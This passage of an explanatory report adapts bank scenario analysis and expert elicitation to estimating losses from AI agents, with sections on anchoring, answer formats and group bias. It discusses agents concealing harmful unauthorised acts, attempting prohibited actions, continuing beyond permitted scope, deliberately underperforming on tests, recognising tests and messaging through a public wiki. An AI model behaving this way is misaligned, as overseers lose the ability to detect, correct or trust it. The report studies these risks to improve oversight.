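| Damage per success | $0.8m | $0.3m to $1.5m for recovery, plus any ransom |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 128 successful attacks and a loss of about $102m a year. As a check, the study scales up the implied ransom payments to cover all 700 groups and gets about $600m a year, compared with a published estimate of $813m for actual payments in 2024. The rough agreement is encouraging, but some of the assumed shares are little more than guesses, and ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss.

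The 6.4% is itself the product of the success rates of the steps an attack requires, such as getting in, extending access and locking the data. Experts estimate each rate given that the previous step succeeded. Nine of the steps in this scenario can fail, and an average success rate of about 74% across those nine gives 6.4% overall.

The analysts then need values for attackers who have AI. They measure AI capability using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each expert imagines an AI system that reliably solves a particular hacking task but usually fails at harder ones, and estimates each factor for attackers who have that system. Experts repeat this for about five capability levels. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, so it requires 50 best guesses from each expert, each with a range. Nine security specialists gave estimates for this scenario, and language models prompted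 to answer as experts gave estimates for all nine scenarios.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. With the language models' estimates for ransomware, 90% of the results lie between $9m and $1.7bn a year for attackers using the best AI of October 2025. For attackers using AI that can solve every task in the benchmarks, the range is $30m to $2.9bn. Agents have become much more capable since October 2025, so the first range is already out of date.

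These results can't be compared directly with the $102m baseline, because multiplying most likely values doesn't give the average loss when the ranges are lopsided. The study fits a PERT distribution to quantities such as the number of gangs. The mean of that distribution is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Even if the ranges in the table were absolute limits, the means would be 13.5 gangs and 229 attempts, which implies about 55% more attacks than 10 × 200. The facilitator therefore has to define "best guess", as with "typical" at the bank.

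SaferAI's simulation also differs from the bank's. The bank simulated individual years, some with a loss and most without. SaferAI simulated uncertainty about the average annual loss, so $1.7bn is what that average would be if a pessimistic set of assumptions were right. The difference may not matter much for ransomware, with over 100 successful attacks a year, but it matters a great deal for rare events. If an event happens once in 100 years and costs $20m, the average annual loss is $200,000, but no actual year would have a loss of that size.

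### A matching chain for misalignment

Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for loss of control too, since it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline without AI. There are also no gangs to count, so the chain has to start with how much people use the agents. The inputs below are invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic.

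| Quantity | Invented value | Running total per year | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | 10 million a year | 10 million sessions | Usage records |
| Share with privileged access, such as authority to make payments | 1% | 100,000 sessions | Permission settings |
| Chance of a harmful unauthorised act in such a session | 1 in 10,000 | 10 acts | Tests and incident reports |
| Share of acts that nobody detects in time | 5% | 0.5 acts | Exercises with planted acts |
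| Share of undetected acts that cost more than $10m | 2% | 0.01 events | Finance and security staff |

The result is 0.01 events a year, or one per 100 years. Each value must be conditional on the ones before it. The 5%, for example, must refer to harmful acts by agents with privileged access. Experts may find it easier to recall how often staff miss ordinary errors, but an agent may conceal a harmful act, which would make it harder to catch than an ordinary error.

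Dividing up the problem also produces checkable predictions. If the inputs are right, operators should detect 9.5 harmful acts a year, and the chance of detecting none in a year is only about one in 13,000. However, operators cannot tell from the number of detected acts whether agents are behaving well or detection is poor. They would also detect 9.5 acts a year if there were 19 and they caught only half. Then 9.5 acts would go undetected instead of 0.5, and large losses would occur about once in five years instead of once in 100. As Bouke points out, concealment makes estimated failure rates too low.

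The chance of a harmful act depends on both the agent and its surroundings. Bouke separates the chance that an agent attempts something outside its scope from the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In one study that Bouke reviews, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In the invented chain, one harmful act in 10,000 sessions might mean that agents make an attempt in one session in 5,000 and half of those attempts succeed. Developers can reduce attempts through training, and operators can block them by restricting permissions. The two estimates may therefore call for different experts, although what an agent attempts also depends on what it can access. Published tests help little because only 11 of the 102 evaluations Bouke reviews score blocked attempts separately from successful ones.

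Longer sessions raise the rate too, because an agent that fails at a task can try again. Let e be the chance that any one try leads to a harmful act, and h the chance that it ends the session for any reason, including success, giving up or a harmful act. Bouke shows that if both stay constant, the chance of a harmful act within K tries is:

(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

With e at 1.5 in 100,000 and h at 10%, ten tries give about one harmful act in 10,000 sessions, as in the table. Allowing 50 tries raises this by only about half, because most sessions have ended by then. But if the task is impossible and the agent rarely gives up, so that h falls to 1%, 50 tries give about six harmful acts in 10,000 sessions. This concern is realistic, since six of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its permitted scope, and in 13 of the 22 the agent carried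 on instead of stopping. A panel may do better to estimate impossible tasks separately than to guess an average over all tasks.

### Errors that several estimates share

Suppose each of the five inputs could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the combined error is a factor of about 3^√5, or 12, because the spreads of independent errors add as squares on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are fully correlated, all five inputs are too high or too low together, and the combined error is a factor of 3^5, or 243.

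| Correlation between errors | Combined error | Range around one in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Factor of 12 | One in 1,200 years to about one in 9 years |
| 0.5 for every pair | Factor of 70 | One in 7,000 years to 0.7 a year |
| Full | Factor of 243 | One in 24,000 years to 2.4 a year |

Full correlation is an extreme case. A developer should also know the number of sessions and have a fair idea of the permissions. If only the last three inputs are uncertain, the combined error is a factor of about 7 if the errors are independent and 27 if they are fully correlated. Either is still a wide range for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

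Some correlation is likely, because an expert who underestimates how capable agents have become could underestimate both how well they hide their actions and how much damage they can do. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about misuse, noting that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. They find that most current risk models assume independence, usually without justification. But modelling every correlation isn't easy, since five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45.

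In each draw, SaferAI's simulation takes all the factors from the same expert, which deals with part of the problem. If one expert is pessimistic about everything, that pessimism carries through the whole chain. But the simulation cannot reveal a mistake that the whole panel makes. Murray and colleagues give the important example that tests may understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers did not draw out its full ability or because the system deliberately underperformed. This would make the estimates too low in every scenario.

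A panel can make such a shared cause explicit by estimating the chain twice, once assuming the tests are accurate and once assuming they badly understate the agent's abilities. The experts then estimate how likely each assumption is. This takes more work, but it puts the disagreement about testing in one place instead of spreading it across five inputs.

### Failures that several copies share

Even if every estimate is correct, an average frequency can hide the way failures cluster. All 10 million sessions may run on the same version of a model. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that this version is ten times worse than average, with 0.1 events a year, and a 90% chance that it causes no events at all. The mean is still 0.01 events a year, but the chance of repeated losses changes:

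| | Same risk in every version | All the risk in a 10% chance of a bad version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean events per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one event in a year | 1.00% | 0.95% |
| Chance of two or more events in a year | One in 20,000 | One in 2,100 |

Two or more events in a year are about nine times as likely if the risk is concentrated in a bad version. That is still improbable, but the difference would matter to an insurer with many customers using the same model. It also affects what people should do after a first loss, because in this example one event proves that the version is bad, and the expected frequency rises from 0.01 to 0.1 a year until the developer replaces it.

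Shared causes have an even larger effect on groups of agents. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. If they always fail together, that chance is 0.1%, but any failure involves all 1,000 agents. Bouke warns against assuming independence just because agents cannot communicate, since a common model, environment or task can also link their failures.

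The misalignment chain misses this kind of loss because it counts only single acts that cost more than $10m. If a faulty update leads 200 agents to lose $100,000 each, the total is $20m, but each loss is far below the threshold. A simulation can include such cases by drawing the quality of the model version once for each simulated year, applying it to every session that year and adding up the losses that share a cause. The experts must then also estimate how likely the next version is to be much worse than the current one.

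### Why the total may be too low

The chain leaves out losses that an agent could cause without privileged access, for example by persuading an employee to make a payment. So even if all five inputs are right, 0.01 a year is only a lower bound on the frequency of $10m losses from misaligned agents.

SaferAI's models have the same limitation. The nine cyber scenarios favour attacks that are already common, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new attacks would need a different approach. If nobody attempts an attack today, the baseline number of actors is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any uplift. Risk analysts sometimes add a "leak" term for the chance that the event happens in a way the model doesn't include, but SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity. The method probably also underestimates losses where a few extreme cases account for much of the damage,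 because experts give ranges for the average rather than for the extremes.

Some of SaferAI's other assumptions push the estimates up. The cyber study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, and it leaves out new measures that defenders might take in response. Adding overlapping scenarios together would also count some losses twice. A total is therefore a lower bound only if the scenarios are distinct and their estimates are not too high.

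Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop thought many current methods might effectively produce lower bounds on risk. Such estimates can still help a developer choose between safeguards. They can also show that a risk is too high. If the acceptable frequency is one failure in 1,000 years, a sound lower bound of one in 100 years is enough to reject the system. But the same estimate cannot show that the system meets a limit of one in ten years, because the omitted pathways might raise the true frequency above that limit.

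A panel could roughly estimate how much it has missed by writing its list of scenarios before looking at a set of recent incidents, then checking how many the list covers. If it covers 15 of 22 incidents, the panel has missed about a third of them. Some cases in Bouke's audit, such as the agents that used a public wiki as a message board, would be a hard test. Published incidents are not a random sample, and the most harmful pathways may not have appeared yet, so the panel could treat the result as a warning about the size of the gap but couldn't rely on it to correct its estimates.

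### How much detail to include

Dividing up a scenario has the same advantages here as in the bank's model of software updates, but experts sometimes know more about an overall result than about its parts. A security specialist may know roughly how often gangs get into companies of a certain size but not how often each method works. Murray and colleagues advise against splitting a step in such cases, because the specialist's overall estimate already includes methods that a list would leave out.

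Estimating probability and damage separately can also mislead when experts picture different events. One expert may estimate the chance of a harmful act while picturing a small unauthorised payment, which is relatively likely but does little damage. Another may estimate the damage while picturing the deletion of a company's main database. Multiplying their answers combines the chance of the small payment with the damage from the deletion, so the result is not a valid estimate for either event.

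Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop shared the UK actuaries' concern that extra detail can create false precision. In the misalignment example, separating sessions from permissions makes sense because records exist for both. Dividing the 2% chance of a large loss into six further steps would help only if the experts had some evidence for those steps. Otherwise, it would be better to keep the single estimate with a wide range.

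The panel can also estimate the final frequency directly, before seeing the result of the chain. If the direct estimate is one failure in ten years and the chain gives one in 100 years, the experts can investigate why the two differ. They may have left a pathway out of the chain, or a vivid recent incident may have inflated the direct estimate.

### Starting from the system's controls

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding failures. Analysts study how people and machines control a system and look for situations in which that control would be inadequate, rather than following a chain of events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to systems that contain AI.

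The analysis starts with the losses that people want to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. Analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions, what carries them out, and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it or give it at the wrong time. Finally, they look for what might cause these unsafe actions, such as a delayed report or a controller with an outdated picture of the system.

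Suppose an agent pays suppliers. A manager must approve any payment above $50,000, and the finance team reviews total spending at the end of each day. The agent misunderstands an instruction and makes 400 payments of $30,000 in one afternoon, totaling $12m. Both controls work as designed, but every payment is below the approval limit and the daily review comes too late. Barrett and colleagues stress such cases, in which a loss occurs although every component behaves as intended, because methods that look for broken components may miss them.

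In the misalignment chain, the same problem would be hidden in the 5% of acts that go undetected. An expert who has seen the approval rule and the daily review might even lower that figure, in the reasonable but mistaken belief that two controls are better than one. STPA would direct attention to the missing control on total spending during the day.

STPA doesn't produce a frequency, however, so it can't show by itself whether a risk exceeds a numerical limit. It also depends on an accurate picture of the system, which may be hard to draw when agents can create their own ways of communicating. Barrett and colleagues limit their framework to a simple control system and leave more complex cases, including systems with several agents, for later work. They also don't try to explain why an agent might become misaligned.

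Barrett and colleagues cite researchers who argue that traditional probabilistic methods cannot deal with loss of control in complex AI systems. That is a good reason not to rely on a chain alone, but decisions about capital, insurance and acceptable risk still need numbers. A chain and STPA work better together, with STPA first so that the experts have a fuller list of scenarios to estimate. The panel would then have the much more specific task of estimating how often the payment agent might pay out more than $10m between one daily review and the next.

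## Anchoring and other errors in individual estimates

To estimate how often the payment agent might overspend, an expert has to turn their knowledge of agents, payments and controls into a number. Psychologists have found that such numbers depend partly on things unrelated to the risk, such as a figure somebody mentioned earlier or the format of the answer. Averaging a panel's answers reduces these errors only if the experts err in different directions, and a figure everyone saw on a slide will tend to shift all their estimates in the same direction.

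### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just considered. People may start from that number and adjust too little, or they may think mostly of facts that support it.

Jacowitz and Kahneman measured the effect in a 1995 experiment that *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* discusses. They asked 156 students at Berkeley to estimate 15 quantities. One group simply gave estimates. The others first judged whether each quantity was more or less than a given number, the anchor, which could be low or high. The size of the effect is the anchoring index:

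(median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the length of the Mississippi, anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles led to median estimates of 300 and 1,500 miles, which gives an index of 0.62. The average over all the quantities was about 0.49. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated several anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and again found large effects.

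Anchoring also affects experts. Northcraft and Neale (1987) asked estate agents and students to value a house after touring it and reading an information pack, in which the researchers varied the listing price. The anchoring index was 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for the students, although the agents generally denied relying on the listing price.

In a bank workshop, the most common anchor is probably last year's answer. *What insurers can learn from banks on scenario analysis* (Regling and Haackert) lists it among the main sources of bias. Suppose the hypothetical bank doubles the size of its payment batches, and an expert with no earlier figure in mind would put the 95% severity quantile at $400m. If last year's $200m influences the expert as strongly as the listing price influenced the estate agents, the answer will be about $320m. The 99.9% annual loss is then about $630m instead of $840m.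 If nothing else changes, most of the error disappears within a few years. But if the right figure doubles every year, as it might for a fast-improving AI agent, the estimate stays about a quarter too low.

The largest known loss is another anchor. Someone in a workshop on payment errors will probably mention Citibank, which mistakenly sent about $900m to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in 2020. A bank with much smaller payments could not lose that much in one mistake. Even a facilitator's sample answer, such as "one in 20 years", can act as an anchor. Taking the example from another subject may not help. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues warn in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that experts can anchor even on irrelevant quantities.

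### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) had people listen to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When 99 people judged whether their list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

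A bank's experts may overestimate a type of fraud that was in the news and underestimate a dull processing error. With AI agents, an expert who has read a dozen articles about the intrusion into Hugging Face may respond as if there had been a dozen intrusions. Experts are likely to underestimate the chance that an agent quietly falsifies a record, because a failure that nobody notices leaves no example to recall.

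A facilitator can ask experts to count incidents instead of relying on an impression, and to state how much agent use those incidents came from. The wording of the question may also help. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports that Williams and Mandel (2007) found people judged probabilities more accurately when the question named both possibilities. A facilitator could therefore ask a panel how likely the agent is to cause a loss above $10m this year, as opposed to causing no such loss. This takes almost no extra effort, although better average accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee better estimates for very rare events.

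### How the scenario is divided

Experts also tend to forget causes that are missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start was due to each cause on a list. One group saw six categories, plus "all other problems", and assigned 7.8% of failures to that last category. Another group saw a list without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% to these three, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%. It rose to only 14%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of error.

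Splitting a cause into parts has a different effect, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain in *Support Theory*. In their theory, people judge the probability of A rather than B by comparing how much evidence comes to mind for each:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s is the strength of that evidence, or "support". A more detailed description of A brings more evidence to mind and so raises its probability. When students estimated the share of deaths due to natural causes, their average answer was 58%. When the question separated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%.

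If a bank divides duplicate payments into software faults, staff errors and supplier failures, its estimate of their total frequency may rise without any new evidence. In the mortality example, splitting raised the total by about a quarter. In the car example, leaving out causes made the estimate for "all other problems" less than a third of what it should have been. For AI agents, where many ways of failing are still unknown, leaving out causes seems a more serious danger than splitting them.

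People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a sequence will succeed, as a cyber-attack requires. In experiments by Bar-Hillel (1973), participants preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble replaced after each draw, to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance of winning, although the first bet wins only 48% of the time. Estimating each step separately can correct this, but small errors in the estimates then multiply. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, lowering the success rate of each of the nine steps by ten percentage points would cut the chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to below 2%.

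A panel can test for these effects by dividing the scenario one way for half its members and another way for the rest. If the totals differ a lot, the analyst should investigate before averaging them. The division should also follow what the experts understand. Rae and Alexander (2017) conclude in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only for well-understood, local causes. A payments specialist may understand why a daily review would miss 400 small transfers, but that knowledge is little help in estimating how often an agent will attempt them.

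### Answer scales for very small probabilities

The answer format can matter more than any of these effects. On a 10-centimetre line from 0 to 1, a probability of one in 1,000 lies a tenth of a millimetre from the end, so an expert can't mark it accurately. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical specialists who used such a line, with only 0, 0.5 and 1 marked on it, to estimate probabilities for cancer of the oesophagus. They felt the line gave them very little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. Imagining 100 patients with particular characteristics did not work well either, because the disease was too rare for the specialists to picture that many.

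The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found an enormous difference between formats in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament materials. In the tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records) estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and later asked respondents from that sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answers were:

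| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Changing the format lowered the graduates' estimates of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000 and their estimates of the risk from AI by a factor of 600,000. If a panel on AI agents were equally sensitive to format, the change could move its forecast from one major loss every two weeks to one every 23,000 years.

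However, the institute changed both the answer format and whether people saw examples. Before answering in the "1 in X" format, people saw ten examples, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. These may have anchored people to very small answers, just as a percentage scale may encourage answers between 1% and 99%. Separating the two effects would require testing both formats with and without the examples. The result also doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth.

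Specialists might be less sensitive to this effect. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute expected it to be smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but experts on AI agents may have no settled view on how often a particular payment control will fail.

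People usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once asked to think about the possibility, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, from the same institute. A workshop that spends an afternoon on one scenario could therefore raise the scenario's estimated frequency just by discussing it.

The "1 in X" format also makes risks hard to compare. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger. For probabilities below 1%, it suggests expected frequencies, such as 3 in every 10,000. This format suits AI agents because they do many similar tasks. Experts can more easily estimate how many harmful acts to expect in 100,000 privileged sessions than the probability of one in a single session.

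For events that are rare even across a fleet, the panel could use a scale whose bands each cover rates ten times lower than the last. Murray and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), with bands that span orders of magnitude. But the choice of bands can influence the answers. When Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked Germans how much television they watched, 37.5% reported more than two and a half hours a day when most of the answer options were above that level, and 16.2% did when most were below it. A scale for agent failures should therefore extend well beyond the answers the analyst expects, in both directions.

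As in the bank workshop, the facilitator can restate each answer in another form, for example by turning 0.1% a year into one event a year among 1,000 similar companies. If the expert then wants to change the answer, they did not firmly believe the first number.

### Overconfident ranges and the four-step question

Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. People's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time, and knowing the subject may not help. When IT professionals answered questions about their own industry, their ranges were centred closer to the truth than students' but also narrower, so they missed about as often.

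People may set ranges that are too narrow because they think of too little evidence before setting the limits. Soll and Klayman (2004) found less overconfidence when people gave the lower and upper limits as two separate estimates, which may have made them search their memories twice. Overconfidence also depends on the required level of confidence. As Mandel and colleagues report, Budescu and Du (2007) found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide.

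The four-step question lets experts choose their own level of confidence:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the range contains the true value?

Hemming and colleagues use the words "realistically" and "plausible" to discourage experts from giving useless limits, such as 0% and 100%. They usually restrict the fourth answer, the expert's confidence that the range contains the truth, to between 50% and 100%, since a lower figure would mean the expert thought the truth probably lay outside the range.

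The analyst then has to convert the ranges to a common level of confidence. Mandel and colleagues do this by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each limit by S/C, where C is the expert's confidence and S is the level the analyst wants. Suppose an expert expects the payment agent to overspend by more than $10m once in 100 years, with plausible limits of once in 1,000 years and once in 10 years. If the expert is 60% confident in that range, converting it to an 80% range multiplies both distances by 80/60, or 1.33. Applying the formula directly to the frequencies gives a lower limit of −0.002 events a year, which is impossible. Applying it on a logarithmic scale gives a range from about once in 2,150 years to once in 4.6 years.

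Even this range may be too narrow. If the expert's uncertainty followed a lognormal distribution, widening the range from 60% to 80% confidence would require a multiplier of 1.52, and the range would run from about one in 3,300 years to one in 3 years. Asking for confidence last spares the expert some difficult statistics, but the analyst must also assume a distribution.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four-step question in three studies with 79 health and ecology specialists, who predicted disease rates or populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident by 11.9 percentage points but a substantial improvement on earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-step question appeared to work better than asking directly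 for a range at a fixed confidence level. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the advantage could be large or negligible.

The remaining error could lead a bank to greatly underestimate its losses. In the duplicate-payment example, the 90% severity quantile is about $120m. If the experts were as overconfident as the specialists in these studies, and their misses were split equally between the two ends of the range, $120m would be about the 84% quantile. The 99.9% annual loss would then be about $800m instead of $350m. Park and Budescu show that combining several people's ranges can reduce overconfidence further, so the analyst shouldn't rely on the question format alone.

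Asking for the limits first is meant to make experts consider extreme cases before they settle on a best estimate that could become an anchor. The evidence for this order is weaker than the evidence for the four steps as a whole. *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (Bruza, Welsh and colleagues) cites one study in which giving an estimate first narrowed the range and another in which it widened the range.

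Mandel and colleagues tested the effect of asking for the range before the best estimate in three online experiments with 550 members of the public. This order reduced the average error of the best estimates from about 22 to about 20 percentage points, but only one of nine separate comparisons was statistically significant. It had no significant effect on the width of the ranges or on how often they contained the true value. An analyst who needs a range must ask for it anyway, so asking for it first is sensible, but it is a minor safeguard. The experiments also used everyday questions with answers between 0% and 100%, so they provide little evidence about frequency estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

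For one-off events, such as whether a particular model version will cause a catastrophe this year, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question because being "70% confident" in a probability is hard to interpret. They ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend using only the best estimate in later calculations. They think that asking for the lowest and highest estimates probably improves the best one, but acknowledge that researchers haven't tested this enough.

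### When the evidence is also an anchor

Experts need to know base rates (how often similar events have happened), but any base rate can also anchor their estimates. In *Biases in scenario analyses and how to mitigate them*, Meyer and Seibt describe facing this problem before a workshop with more than ten senior managers, when they debated whether to show the managers all the available figures on losses and controls or only the scenario's storyline.

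Hemming and colleagues would hold back the background data until the experts make their first private estimates. This stops the bank's figures from influencing everyone at once and leaves a record of what the experts thought beforehand. But the experts may anchor on their own guesses. Hanea and colleagues report that experts in several studies stayed close to their first answers and changed them only when they heard good reasons. Experts may have useful experience to draw on when they first estimate a familiar payment error, but very little for an AI agent failure they have never seen, and the data that follow might not correct that guess enough.

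An expert should give a relevant base rate a lot of weight, but anchoring is harmful because people also give weight to irrelevant numbers. Even an accurate record of earlier AI systems can mislead. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal says that a count of past deaths from AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction.

Showing several base rates makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. For the payment agent, the panel could compare these:

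| Base rate | Why it is relevant | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large payment errors by staff | Same accounts and controls | Too low if an agent can make many more payments before anyone notices |
| Fraud by employees | Involves concealment | People's motives may not apply to agents |
| Harmful acts in tests of the agent | Same model and tools | Too high if the tests provoke failures, too low if the agent recognises them |
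| Reported losses from other companies' agents | Real use | Too low if companies keep losses secret, too high if analysts miss much of the successful use |

If these rates range from once in 5 years to once in 500 years, an expert who gives a range of once in 40 to once in 60 years needs to justify such a narrow range. But the analyst chooses which rates to include, and four rates that all come from banking could falsely suggest agreement. At least one should come from tests or real use of agents.

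The third remedy, arguing against the anchor, has the best direct evidence. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after suggesting either a high or a low price. When the experts first had to think of reasons why the suggested price might be wrong, the gap between the two groups' valuations shrank by about two-thirds. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had people make an estimate, imagine it was wrong, and then estimate again. The average of their two answers was more accurate than the average from people who simply answered twice.

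For a rare failure, each expert could write down the best case for a higher frequency and the best case for a lower one, with an estimate for each. Arguing in only one direction would be risky, because thinking hard about how a disaster could happen may make it seem more likely. If the two estimates are once in 10 years and once in 1,000 years, the analyst shouldn't average the frequencies, because the result, about once in 20 years, comes almost entirely from the higher one. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, gives once in 100 years.

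This remedy is most useful for AI agents when a widely reported incident dominates the experts' thinking, because withholding data cannot remove an anchor they already have. The facilitator should mention the incident openly and ask what would make a repeat more likely (such as wider permissions) and less likely (such as a control the developer has since added). The facilitator should also show the experts how uncertain a rate estimated from one event is. With one comparable incident in three years of industry-wide use, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 120 years to nearly two a year, even assuming a constant rate and no missed incidents.

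For a less familiar failure, such as an agent concealing a discrepancy, several base rates would help more, because the experts may have no strong anchor to argue against and little experience to draw on. The facilitator could also measure how much the choice of base rate matters by showing each half of the panel a different relevant rate before everyone sees the full set. If one group sees a rate of once in 10 years and estimates once in 30, while the other sees once in 1,000 years and estimates once in 300, the base rates differ by a factor of 100. The choice between them would have changed the estimated risk by a factor of ten, which is an anchoring index of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale.

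## Group discussion, groupthink and incentives

Experts who have avoided anchoring may still change their estimates to defer to a senior colleague, such as the head of payments. They may also agree only because they have all read the same documents, which makes their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Or they may deliberately understate a risk because a high estimate would hurt their own interests. These problems need different remedies. Letting experts answer in private reduces deference, but it doesn't give them new information, and they can still understate a risk just as easily.

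### Deference to senior or confident people

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched another line in length, after a group of actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. The students repeated the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although people who judged alone almost never made a mistake. When one actor gave the right answer, the students' errors fell by about three-quarters.

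Rae and Alexander point out that discussion works best for problems like riddles, where everyone recognises the solution when they hear it. Experts can't recognise a correct risk estimate this way, or see the right answer as Asch's students could, so a persuasive expert may well be wrong. Groups also tend to work towards consensus and may adopt the view of their most confident or senior member, an effect known as groupthink. This does little harm when most people know the answer, but when most people are wrong, the least confident person is more likely to be right. A panel facing a new kind of agent failure can't tell which situation it is in.

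There is little evidence on how much deference distorts bank workshops. The Basel Committee surveyed 42 banks on whether they dealt with five named biases, but groupthink was not one of them. Only one bank, in Japan, reported using votes to gather scenario estimates. The experiments give good reason to expect the problem in banks, but they don't show how far deference moves a typical estimate.

### Agreement based on the same information

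Averaging works because some experts guess too high and others too low. If one expert estimates that a failure happens once in 10 years and another says once in 1,000 years, the geometric mean is once in 100 years. If that is the true rate, the average is right, although each expert was wrong by a factor of 10. But if the true rate is once in 5 years, both experts' estimates of the rate are too low, and the average is wrong by a factor of 20. That is no better than picking one expert at random, since their errors are factors of 2 and 200, which also average 20 on a logarithmic scale.

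The benefit of a larger panel therefore depends on how similar the experts' errors are. Suppose all the experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n of them is then only as good as averaging this many independent experts:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, nine experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. A panel of 100 would be equivalent to 1.98, and no panel could exceed two.

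Experts on AI agents probably make strongly correlated errors, because much of the evidence comes from a few developers. If nine experts read the same test report and the agent recognised that it was being tested, all nine may underestimate how often it conceals its actions. They would then agree closely because they had all read the same misleading report.

Discussion can add to the correlation among experts' judgments. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students answer factual questions several times. When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates converged and their confidence rose, but the group's average barely became more accurate. The questions covered facts such as Swiss population figures, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about expert panels. Still, a workshop could easily produce agreement and confidence in the same way, with little gain in accuracy.

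A facilitator can check whether experts are relying on the same evidence by asking each of them what most influenced their estimate. If eight out of nine name the same report, the panel should look for other sources before adding more experts.

### Deliberate shading

Bank supervisors call the deliberate shading of estimates motivational bias. In the duplicate-payment example, a modest cut in the severity estimate lowered the 99.9% annual loss by about $100m. The experts in the workshop often work for the payments unit. If the bank charged that unit 10% a year for the capital needed to cover this scenario, the reduction would save it about $10m a year.

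In *Is Operational Risk Regulation Forward-looking and Sensitive to Current Risks?* (2018), Migueis, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, argues that scenario analysis probably can't support a credible capital requirement unless banks have a reason to estimate honestly. Migueis adds that banks may avoid writing down a frank estimate of a legal risk because the estimate could increase their liability if it became public.

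Only 14 of the 42 banks in the Basel Committee's survey had explicitly addressed distortion caused by assessors' conflicting interests. European Union rules (2018) later required scenario processes to reduce it. US regulators recommended a cruder safeguard, under which banks should not use scenarios to lower an estimate based on loss data. This gives assessors less reason to understate risk, but it also prevents an honest panel from correcting a loss record that overstates it. A failure that has never happened may have no loss-based estimate, in which case the safeguard would not apply.

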